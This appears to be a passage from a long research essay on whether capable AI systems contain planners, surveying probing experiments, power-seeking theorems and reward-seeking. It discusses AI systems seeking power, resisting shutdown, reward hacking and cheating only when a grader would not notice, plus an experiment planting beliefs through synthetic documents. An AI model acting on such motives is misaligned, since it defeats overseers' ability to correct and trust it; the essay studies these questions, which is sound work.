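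Another obstacle is the number of questions required. Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that the investigator can ask unlimited questions and get the agent's exact policy each time. In practice, an investigator sees one action at a time. Their algorithm estimates a switch point by trying random mixtures and counting how often the agent picks each option. In the example with treatment A, 100 random mixtures would locate the switch at 5/9 with a standard error of about 0.05. The cure rate calculated from it would have a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to reliably distinguish 80% from 65%. If the agent chose deterministically and switched only once, the investigator could halve the range with each question and reach a precision of one in a thousand after ten. An agent with some regret may go back and forth around the switch point, which would make this method unreliable.

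Levine asks how many experiments it takes to recover the causal graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number grows with the agent's regret. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with networks of two binary variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

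## Looking for a decision core inside the system

Recovering a world model from an agent's choices does not show how the agent makes those choices. The agent may predict and compare the results of its options, or it may rely on a large stock of habits that happen to work. Yudkowsky has long argued that habits are not enough to solve hard problems, which require a search over consequences. Other researchers have tried to turn this claim into a theorem, or to find the search inside trained networks.

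### The argument from hard problems

In September 2021, Yudkowsky put the argument to Richard Ngo in a series of online conversations. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to an outcome. Very few possible sequences would build a rocket, so anything that reliably finds one must somehow select actions by what they lead to. He thought this followed from the task itself, regardless of how the system doing it works. He asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs always result in more paperclips. It has no beliefs or desires, but it would be at least as dangerous as a mind that wanted paperclips.

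A system could follow rules instead of searching, as staff in a large organisation do, but Yudkowsky argued that a rulebook covering every observation would be unmanageably long, because the world is complicated and even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to achieve. He also expected any search that training produced to be general. A machine that can drive red cars but not blue ones is possible in principle, but the first machine training finds that can drive red cars will probably drive blue ones too. For the same reason, he expected an AI that could design nanotechnology to also be good at outwitting people, unless its developers found a way to prevent it.

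Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that it might be somewhat safer, but said it would become dangerous as soon as somebody gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation. One reader pointed out that Ngo's planner takes both a situation and a goal as inputs, and that Yudkowsky had not said which goal would make it dangerous.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, suggests that for almost any ambitious goal, most plans likely to succeed would be bad for people. Its example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth claims that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of doing so are bad for people, because human values are complicated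 and few effective plans happen to respect them. An operator could read the plans and reject the harmful ones, but would have to recognise them, and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

Ngo replied that the argument has the same form if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", "solve the Riemann hypothesis", "found a billion-dollar company" or "take over the galaxy", yet it clearly fails for chess. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and asked what determines whether it holds for curing cancer. People need a lot of agency to do medical research, but they are also poorly adapted to abstract thought, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. A system with a different history might manage the research with much less agency. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled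 it is with the outside world. Ngo agreed, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

The chess example shows that the range of options matters as much as the search. A chess program ranks legal moves, which do not include bribing the opponent. An AI agent with a web browser and a budget has many more options. Wentworth's argument therefore applies to systems that search over actions affecting people, and a search over something else need not be dangerous.

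Ngo guessed that the argument would also fail for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky had similarly allowed in 2021 that a system with a shallow understanding of mathematics, a vast memory and a deep search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture.

### Ngo's demand for predictions

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky about the evidence for the theory, Ngo noted that Yudkowsky's early writing had concentrated on AI systems that improve themselves, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without much self-improvement. Ngo concluded that a theory can be right about its subject and still be a poor guide to events, and he suspected that this might also be true of the theory about search over consequences. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments about self-improvement had not failed; something else had happened first. He said that another surprise was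 possible, but that people should not count on one that happened to solve their problem.

Ngo wanted successful predictions, because a deep theory usually explains things that nobody had thought to apply it to. Yudkowsky's best evidence was already familiar. Evolution shaped people to run around the savannah, yet they went to the moon, and if a regulation stops someone from making money, they look for a way round it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, whose clearest predictions sound like common sense. He also said that natural selection and human beings were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from. Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are the main protection against this.

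Yudkowsky predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible futures. He expected that, by default, it will roughly multiply these weights to decide how to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

The evidence since then is mixed. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to larger language models support the first part of the prediction. However, the models Zhou and Ackerman studied did not work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, even though effort is the kind of limited resource Yudkowsky described. His prediction was about systems that solve many novel problems, and it is debatable which models qualify.

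Ngo also described a kind of AI that might be useful before it became dangerous. It could run scientific experiments for hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to work that long. Yudkowsky doubted that this limit would last. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) but could handle about 4,000. Levine's figure of sixteen hours for software tasks in May 2026 is within Ngo's range, but if it doubled every seven months, it would reach a 40-hour working week in about nine months and a working month in about two years.

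### Means and ends without one outermost goal

A system can reason about means and ends without having one fixed, overriding goal. If someone orders coffee, a delivery robot works out that it needs a key. If the next order is to leave the door locked, it stops looking for the key. It doesn't need a lasting goal that explains both behaviours. Wentworth's description of search in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* is consistent with this. He describes a process that takes in any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan, so the goal comes from outside the search. The goal also came from outside the search for the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

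Yudkowsky did not claim that every capable system has a tidy core. A cat catches mice partly because earlier successes and failures made many small adjustments throughout its brain. These adjustments all favour catching the mouse, though few involve any search at the time. In his view, humans also contain only fragments of consequentialism, and they get results to the extent that these fragments add up to actual consequentialism. When Ngo described an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money, Yudkowsky said that an observer could see honour as a way of steering towards some outcome, even if the agent could not.

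One reader proposed separating "outcome pumps", which reliably bring about an outcome, from consequentialists, which do the predicting and evaluating themselves. Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget about consequentialists and think only about powerful outcome pumps, because one should understand the work a system does before the mechanism that does it.

This makes his claim easier to defend but less predictive. A robot that borrows its goals will drop the coffee order when a new one arrives, while a robot with a fixed outermost goal of delivering coffee may treat the new order as an obstacle. The owner needs to know which kind they have, even though both are effective at delivering coffee.

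### From a definition to a conjecture

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, gives the usual structural definition of an optimiser as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as plans or policies, for ones that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. They call a trained network of this kind a *mesa-optimiser*, to distinguish it from the training process, which is also an optimiser. They mainly worry that the network's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. An investigator applying the definition would look for candidates that the system compares and an objective that it scores them by.

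*Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page on the discussion site LessWrong, lists a 2019 post in which the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He thought the question was badly specified but still worth asking. The answer is trivially yes if one defines agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce.

A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample, but Garrabrant pointed out that something agent-like may have been needed to fill it in. The longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history or in whatever process brought it to our attention. A commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine in response to the same stimulus, and Garrabrant was inclined to count the evolution that produced it. This version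 is more likely to be true, but it is less useful to someone inspecting an AI system. For example, every calculator has an agent in its history because people designed it, but knowing this does not help to predict what the calculator will do.

Wentworth's 2022 version requires the structure to be inside the system. In this version, a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system gets larger or more powerful. Both must be *modules*, which exchange information with the rest of the system only through a narrow channel. The search process takes in a goal and outputs a plan. It does not have to list possible actions and evaluate each one, a method Wentworth calls brute force.

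Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, offered $5,000 for a precise statement and full proof. Wentworth set strict conditions for judging attempts. A proof that a system merely behaves like a planner gets no credit, which rules out the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem. The environment must have an enormous number of hidden states, as the real world does. A disproof must meet a higher standard than a proof, because it must cover every realistic way of making the claim precise.

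Commenters looked for systems that steer the world without planning. One suggested a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses a security flaw to take over many others. It has no world model, but it also stops working once someone fixes the flaw, so it does not steer robustly. Another described a more serious problem, a planner with no separate world model:

1. Start with any plan.
2. Sample several possible models of the world, and score each by how well it fits the observations.
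3. Adjust the plan in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to models with higher scores.
4. Repeat.

The plan should be the same as if the system had first settled its beliefs and then planned, but the system never stores those beliefs, and its code mixes modelling with planning. This is a good objection to the idea that modelling and planning must be separate modules. The system still evaluates consequences in step 3, so the example does not show that a system can manage without doing so. The commenter suggested that the most efficient version of such an algorithm might have to separate modelling from planning, but nobody has shown this.

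### Altair's set-up

Alex Altair and a team of six worked on the agent structure problem in early 2024. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes the theorem they would like to prove. It uses "agent" to mean a policy with three parts: a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their results, and a representation of values that selects among those results.

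1. Divide the world into a policy and an environment. At each time step, the environment produces an observation, the policy updates its memory and produces an action, and the environment changes in response.
2. Choose a class of environments that is varied enough to defeat simple tricks. If every environment were a maze without loops, a policy that always followed the left-hand wall would reach the end each time.
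3. Choose a class of policies that includes planners, lookup tables and everything in between.
4. Run every policy in every environment for T steps, and score it by the states that the environment passes through.
5. Discard every policy whose score falls short of the ideal by more than ε.
6. Discard every policy whose description is longer than L. This limit must be generous enough to keep at least one agent, since no very short program performs well.
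7. Give each remaining policy a degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

The hoped-for theorem would give a minimum degree of agent structure for any run length T, permitted shortfall ε and description length L. This minimum should approach 1 as T grows and as ε and L shrink. An engineer could then work out how agent-like a network must be from its size, how long it ran and how well it performed.

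Nobody has defined the degree of agent structure in step 7, and most of the other objects are also only outlined. The post says the idea is therefore not yet a conjecture, because a conjecture has to be either true or false. It also allows that some policies may perform perfectly without any agent structure, and says a proof of this would be equally exciting.

### Why the length limit is necessary

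Step 6 limits the length of policies because of lookup tables. Any deterministic policy has an equivalent lookup table, which lists the action the policy would take after each possible sequence of observations. The table behaves identically in every environment, so it gets the same score, and step 5 can never remove one without the other. Without a limit on length, there would always be a perfect policy with no agent structure, and the theorem would be false.

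The limit works because tables grow so fast. With two possible observations at each step, there are about a billion possible histories after 30 steps. The table needs an entry for each of these and for every shorter history, about 2.1 billion in all, and one more step doubles its size. A program that computes its actions can stay almost the same length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, by Alfred Harwood, shows that even with the most efficient encoding, the table still grows with the number of entries.

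Language models also cannot be pure lookup tables, because the tables would be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token prompts. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is less than one bit per prompt.

But excluding tables does not establish that a system plans. A limit on length favours the wall-following policy, which is very short and has no interesting structure. Many programs also combine computation with lookup. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* described one that divides its input by some number and looks up the remainder. Harwood agreed that programs vary continuously in efficiency, but held that tables are still distinctive because one can point to the row that links a particular input to its output.

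*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, from March 2026, applies a hybrid of this kind to language models. It describes a model as selecting, from an enormous collection of small computations, those that suit the text. Commenters objected that this underestimates how much information a model can retain while generating text. Each token carries only a few bits, but the model can also use its internal states from earlier positions, so a decision made in an early layer can affect later words without appearing in the text. Another objection was that enough shallow circuits can produce almost any behaviour, including planning.

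Enlarging the class of environments can also filter out lookup tables. A large enough class will include a situation for which a finite table has no row, but which a planner may still handle. Shah's reversed game of noughts and crosses is a small-scale example.

### What has been proved

No one has proved or disproved that robust agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls this claim a "pre-formal conjecture". Existing results concern how much information a successful system must use.

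One is a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. Suppose a cup is equally likely to be at any of eight positions around a turntable, and the robot can turn it by any number of positions. If the robot chooses the turn without looking, the cup is still equally likely to be anywhere. If it brings the cup to the front every time, it has removed three bits of uncertainty. According to the theorem,

uncertainty removed ≤ the most that any policy could remove without looking + information that the action carries about the starting state

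The robot's turns must therefore carry at least three bits of information about where the cup was. If a spring always returned the cup to the front, a robot that never looked would do just as well, and the theorem's lower bound would be zero bits.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, asked how much one can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal in it. If the environment has n states and m actions, and the observer starts with no reason to expect any action to be better than another, each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is equally likely to be optimal. Learning which one is optimal therefore provides n log₂ m bits. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, far less than a full description of the environment, which needs 100 probability distributions, one for each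 state-action pair. Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the form of any internal world model.

A policy can carry information about its environment without containing a planner, so neither result answers Garrabrant's question. The theorems about recovering world models from behaviour don't answer it either, for the same reason.

Dovetail explains why either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is true, a system's score in training puts a lower limit on how agent-like it is inside. If it is false, there could be systems that are reliable across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. That expectation needs more support, because Arbital predicted many of the same problems from systems that reliably bring about an outcome without forecasting it. Yudkowsky's time machine is an extreme example of such a system.

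### Testing a trained network for planning

Investigators do not have to wait for a theorem, because they can open up a particular network and look. The experiments that have been most informative follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Decide what a planner would have to represent that a system of habits would not, such as the move it intends to make after next.
2. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read this from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). Train another on an untrained network, to check that the probe is not working out the answer by itself.
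3. Change the activations so that they represent something else, such as a different move.
4. Check that the network's behaviour changes in the way the supposed plan predicts, and that random changes of the same size do not have this effect.

Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because a network can contain information that it never uses. A probe might read the colour of the cup from the delivery robot's activations even if the colour doesn't affect anything the robot does.

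An early example is *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner and colleagues (2024). They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the search that normally accompanies it, using puzzles in which the network finds a single best line of play. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. By replacing activations with ones from an altered position, they found that the squares involved in future moves were unusually important to the network's choice of its first move. They also found components that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

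The network's present choice depends on a representation of a future move, which is good evidence that it looks ahead. This is weaker evidence of a decision core, because a network can follow one good line without comparing several. The network was also trained on games in which the full program searched, so it may have learned to imitate the results of a search.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

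In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush and colleagues (2025), examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning algorithm or model of the game. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

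Bush and colleagues searched the network for two things that a planner would need. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether and from which direction the player would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would later be pushed off it. Together, the predictions form a map of the route that the network seems to have planned. The map became more accurate with more computation, even when the player was made to stand still for several steps at the start of a level. The network also solved more levels with this extra time. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra time.

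They then tested whether the plans affected behaviour. In levels with a short route and a long one, they altered the activations to represent the long route, and the network usually took it. This satisfies step 4, because the change had a specific meaning and the behaviour usually matched it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), describes part of the algorithm in a similar network. Certain groups of activations each stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can replace them.

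The Sokoban networks come closer than the chess network to the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because they build possible routes and reject those that fail. They also show that training by trial and error can produce planning in a network that nobody designed to plan, as Yudkowsky expected. But the goal is the same in every level, so these experiments cannot show whether the networks have the kind of general search process Wentworth describes, which would accept a new goal and return a plan for it. Ngo could fairly reply that the networks plan only where boxes go.

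### A language model on a grid

Language models are a better test of general search because they accept goals in their prompts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a maze and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from completely open to full of walls.

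Some of the model's behaviour already suggested that the goal in the prompt was not the only influence on it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This attraction to keys looks more like one of Yudkowsky's fragments than a single objective governing every move.

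To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to predict what each square contained from the model's activations just before it began to reason in writing. On 11 by 11 mazes, the best probe classified about 76% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The best probe placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes, but it was much worse at finding walls.

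A rough map of this kind could explain some of the model's mistakes, because a move can be wrong in the real maze but right on the map. Across the different sizes of maze, about 58% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. However, the 58% should be compared with the rate expected by chance. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them lead towards the goal, so a random mistake would also look right on an inaccurate map fairly often. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better (87%) than the decoded map (82.5%). The fit improved when the analysis allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also makes any given move more likely to count as optimal.

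The study also looked for plans. A second kind of probe had to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. Its accuracy depended on whether it used activations from before or after the written reasoning:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
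| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode at the expense of the longer route. The map of the maze also became harder to decode, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Most of the 7.3% accuracy on five-move plans could come from a rough sense of where the goal is, so comparing it with random guessing makes it look more impressive than it is. Guessing each time between the two directions that lead towards the goal would get five moves right about 3% of the time, and taking into account that paths tend to continue in a straight line would raise that figure.

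The interventions mostly failed to change the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a maze in which the model or the goal was in a different place and inserted them into a run on the original maze. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer, either at the text of the maze or immediately before the model's answer. Replacing every layer at the text of the maze is almost the same as showing the model a different maze, so it reveals little about how the model chooses a route.

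A probe can therefore find a map in a place where changing the map makes no difference. The model may keep copies of the map elsewhere, or the probe may have found a by-product of some other computation. Arghal and colleagues describe these interventions as preliminary and leave the causal question open.

Interventions have worked better on a simpler kind of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed the word it was going to use, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to another rhyme. The model therefore represents how a line should end and chooses earlier words to get there, which is a small example of working backwards from a goal that lasts for one line.

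Failing to find a planner is also only weak evidence that there isn't one. Yudkowsky warned against checking a brain neuron by neuron and concluding that it contains no consequentialism, because the planning may be spread across many parts that each look like a habit. A more informative experiment would change only the goal that a network represents and leave its model of the world intact. A network with a general search process should then produce a competent plan for the new goal, including in situations that never came up in training. A collection of habits would be more likely to keep acting towards the old goal or stop acting competently.

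## Predicting what an optimising agent will seek

The *instrumental convergence thesis* can help predict what a system will seek when an investigator has concluded that it plans but cannot tell what its final goal is. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate ones, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in its usual form in 2012. An instrumental goal is convergent if achieving it improves the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The standard example is staying in operation, since a robot that has been destroyed cannot deliver coffee or water plants. Other proposed examples are gaining resources and information, becoming more intelligent and protecting one's final goals from change.

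Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many of these are forms of power. Tarsney also separates the thesis from the argument for catastrophe that people build on it. The theorems about power concern only the tendency to seek it, while the argument for catastrophe needs at least two further premises: that developers cannot be confident, before they release a system, that they have removed a default tendency to seek power, and that a system with superhuman abilities and a desire for power would endanger humanity.

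### Two doors

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes. In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors. The first leads to one final state, and the second leads to a room from which the agent can move to any of three other final states. The agent stays in its final state forever and is patient enough that only the reward there matters. An observer who doesn't know the four rewards treats them as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. For this observer, each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second door is optimal with probability 3/4.

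The draws need not be independent. Any four different rewards can be arranged among the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is behind the second door. The general proof uses the same symmetry. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. At least half of the arrangements of any reward function therefore favour the larger set, ignoring ties, and the share rises if the larger set contains several copies of the smaller.

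Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect when it starts from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the power behind the first door is 1/2, which is the average of one draw. Behind the second door it is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

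The theorem's best-known application is to shutdown, since a robot that is off stays in one state while a running one can reach many. But the theorem makes strong assumptions, namely that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent fully observes it and follows an optimal policy, and that rewards depend only on states. The result about larger sets of final states also requires a patient agent, since an impatient one might choose a smaller set to get an immediate reward.

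The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the agent can permanently set a lamp behind the first door to any of four colours. If each colour counts as a separate final state, the first door leads to four states and the second to three, so the first is optimal with probability 4/7, even though few people would say that the lamp has made the agent more powerful.

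### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that takes in parameters, such as a utility for each outcome, and returns the probability of each choice. The procedure need only be retargetable, meaning that rearranging the parameters can move its choice from a smaller set of options to a larger one. If each setting that favours the smaller set has several rearrangements that favour the larger, the procedure favours the larger set for most settings.

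For example, suppose an agent chooses among the four final states with probabilities proportional to exp(2 × utility), so that it often errs. One state has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. If the good state is behind the first door, the agent takes that door 71% of the time. If it is one of the three behind the second door, the agent takes the second door 90% of the time. The agent is therefore more likely to take the second door for three of the four possible positions of the good state. Even an agent that always seeks the worst outcome favours the second door in three quarters of the arrangements, because the worst outcome is usually there too.

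The parameters can also be the rewards that developers use in training, in which case the choice is the trained system's behaviour. This brings the theorem closer to real AI systems, but the result then depends on how well training works. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner that explores at random may never leave the first room. If it never does, changing the rewards elsewhere in the game has no effect on what it learns, so developers can't retarget it towards those places.

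### Why counting goals is not enough

Both theorems give a share of possible goals. This share is a probability only for an observer who considers every arrangement of rewards equally likely, and an agent's training is a reason not to. Suppose developers have trained an agent so that it is 90% likely to rank the state behind the first door highest. The agent then has a 10% chance of preferring the second door, even though three quarters of the possible arrangements favour that door.

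Many goals people actually give AI systems are also easier to achieve with power. Even without a theorem about random goals, we can expect a system trained to make a business grow to try to get money. For such systems, this argument is stronger than the theorem, but it relies on knowing something about their goals.

The theorems also concern the states that an agent reaches, so we can infer little from them about agents that care how they act. If an agent cares only about which door it uses, each door is equally likely to be the better one. If it values both acts and final states, and each value is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, the second door is better with probability 0.675. If the values of the acts instead range up to 10, the probability falls to about 0.52.

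Tarsney expects the tendency to survive in a weaker form. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think the agent is more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it, so the more powerful option should remain the more likely choice on balance, as it does in the example of the two doors. But developers train AI systems to refuse certain kinds of action, so those systems may be much more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it.

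### Where power predicts choices

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that most of Bostrom's list follows from rationality. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's present desires, and choices that give it more options later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe.

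Gallow also warns that the thesis can become true by definition. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is necessarily useful. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that several power-seeking theorems offer little support for worries about catastrophe.

Tarsney tries to rescue a general version of the thesis. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, and each position in the tree gives it a set of lotteries over final outcomes that it could bring about. Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions and almost never produces complete indifference. Tarsney then compares four definitions of power:

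| One position is more powerful than another if its lotteries... | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| include all the other's and more | More than half |
| include all the other's, with room to improve on them in every direction | 1 |
| include all the other's and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | At least half |
| include all the other's once the outcomes are relabelled, with room in every direction | More than half |

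The two doors fit the third definition. If we relabel the first door's final state as one of the other three, its only lottery becomes part of what the second door offers. The definition guarantees only a chance of at least half, although the chance in that example is 3/4.

Survival generally fits the first definition, because a surviving agent can usually produce the same results as if it had been destroyed by doing nothing. Free information fits a weaker version of the definition, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney admits that both cases involve some idealisation, and answers the charge of triviality by considering what an agent will risk for power. If one position is more powerful in the second sense, an agent with almost any goal will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

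In most real choices, an agent gives up some possibilities to gain others, so one set of lotteries rarely contains another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict a random agent's choices. One example has four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

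An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take the first position, where it is sure to avoid the bad outcome, rather than the second, where its chance of avoiding it is 5/6. An agent that wants exactly one outcome should take the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common cannot tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

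The problem largely disappears if an agent can get *absolute power*, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in their expected utility. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis has more predictive value if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It would be much less useful in a world with many strong rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want.

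Whether an agent should try to gain absolute power also depends heavily on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose that absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.8 by cooperating with people, it should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it can expect only 0.1, a chance of just over 10% is enough. The theorems do not provide these numbers. Tarsney argues that weak results should not reassure anyone, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

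One agent can also have power without reducing the power of others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping that another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, which is the case that matters for an AI system with goals its developers did not intend.

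### Amodei's doubts about arguing from theory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the danger of power-seeking AI seriously but objects to the claim that it can be derived from first principles. In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. Amodei thinks one hidden assumption is that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests that models are more psychologically complicated and pick up many humanlike motivations from their training text.

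One reply is that the theorems do not require a narrow goal, since a utility function can combine any number of concerns. An agent with many concerns may have even more uses for power. But the theorems apply only if the agent pursues its concerns consistently, and the language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did not work harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

Amodei also makes a more cautious case for concern that does not depend on instrumental convergence. A model with a complicated and unpredictable psychology could become dangerous in many ways, for example by imitating the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on. Amodei is right that the power-seeking theorems are poor forecasts of what a particular model will do, because they leave out how it acquires its goals, but they are more useful for deciding what to test for.

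### Is reward the goal?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which makes the behaviour that earns reward more likely. Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a system trained this way will not necessarily seek reward. The training algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust the system, and the system need not have any concept of it. Betley repeats Turner's example of a robot rewarded for picking up rubbish in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026). The robot may develop a circuit that triggers a grabbing movement whenever rubbish appears near the centre of its view. Training strengthens the circuit because grabbing earned reward, but the circuit responds only to rubbish.

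*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* develops this into a general account of training as selection. A *cognitive pattern* is a computation inside the system that influences its behaviour, and it gains influence when the actions it promotes earn reward. The rubbish-grabbing circuit is one such pattern, and a motivation to seek reward is another. If both produce the same well-rewarded behaviour, reward alone does not determine which one training selects. That depends partly on which was more likely to begin with.

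Several motives close to reward-seeking would also do well under this kind of selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take these motives seriously too, because they carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task. A system that wants its developers to keep it over other versions might behave identically in training, but it would have a reason to care about what happens afterwards.

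Cheating does not reveal whether a system seeks reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward-hacking* (earning high reward by unintended actions) from *reward-seeking* (working out what would earn reward and acting on it). In a well-known case, an AI system playing a boat-racing game earned points by spinning in circles, which was reward-hacking even though the system had no idea what a reward was. By contrast, a model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could cheat on a coding test but decides not to because the grader might notice. Because it behaves exactly as its developers wanted, they would have to change its beliefs about the grader to discover its motive.

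### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with several models at Apollo Research and OpenAI. A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's work. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a matter of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.
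2. Generate thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, which imply that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use single quotation marks.

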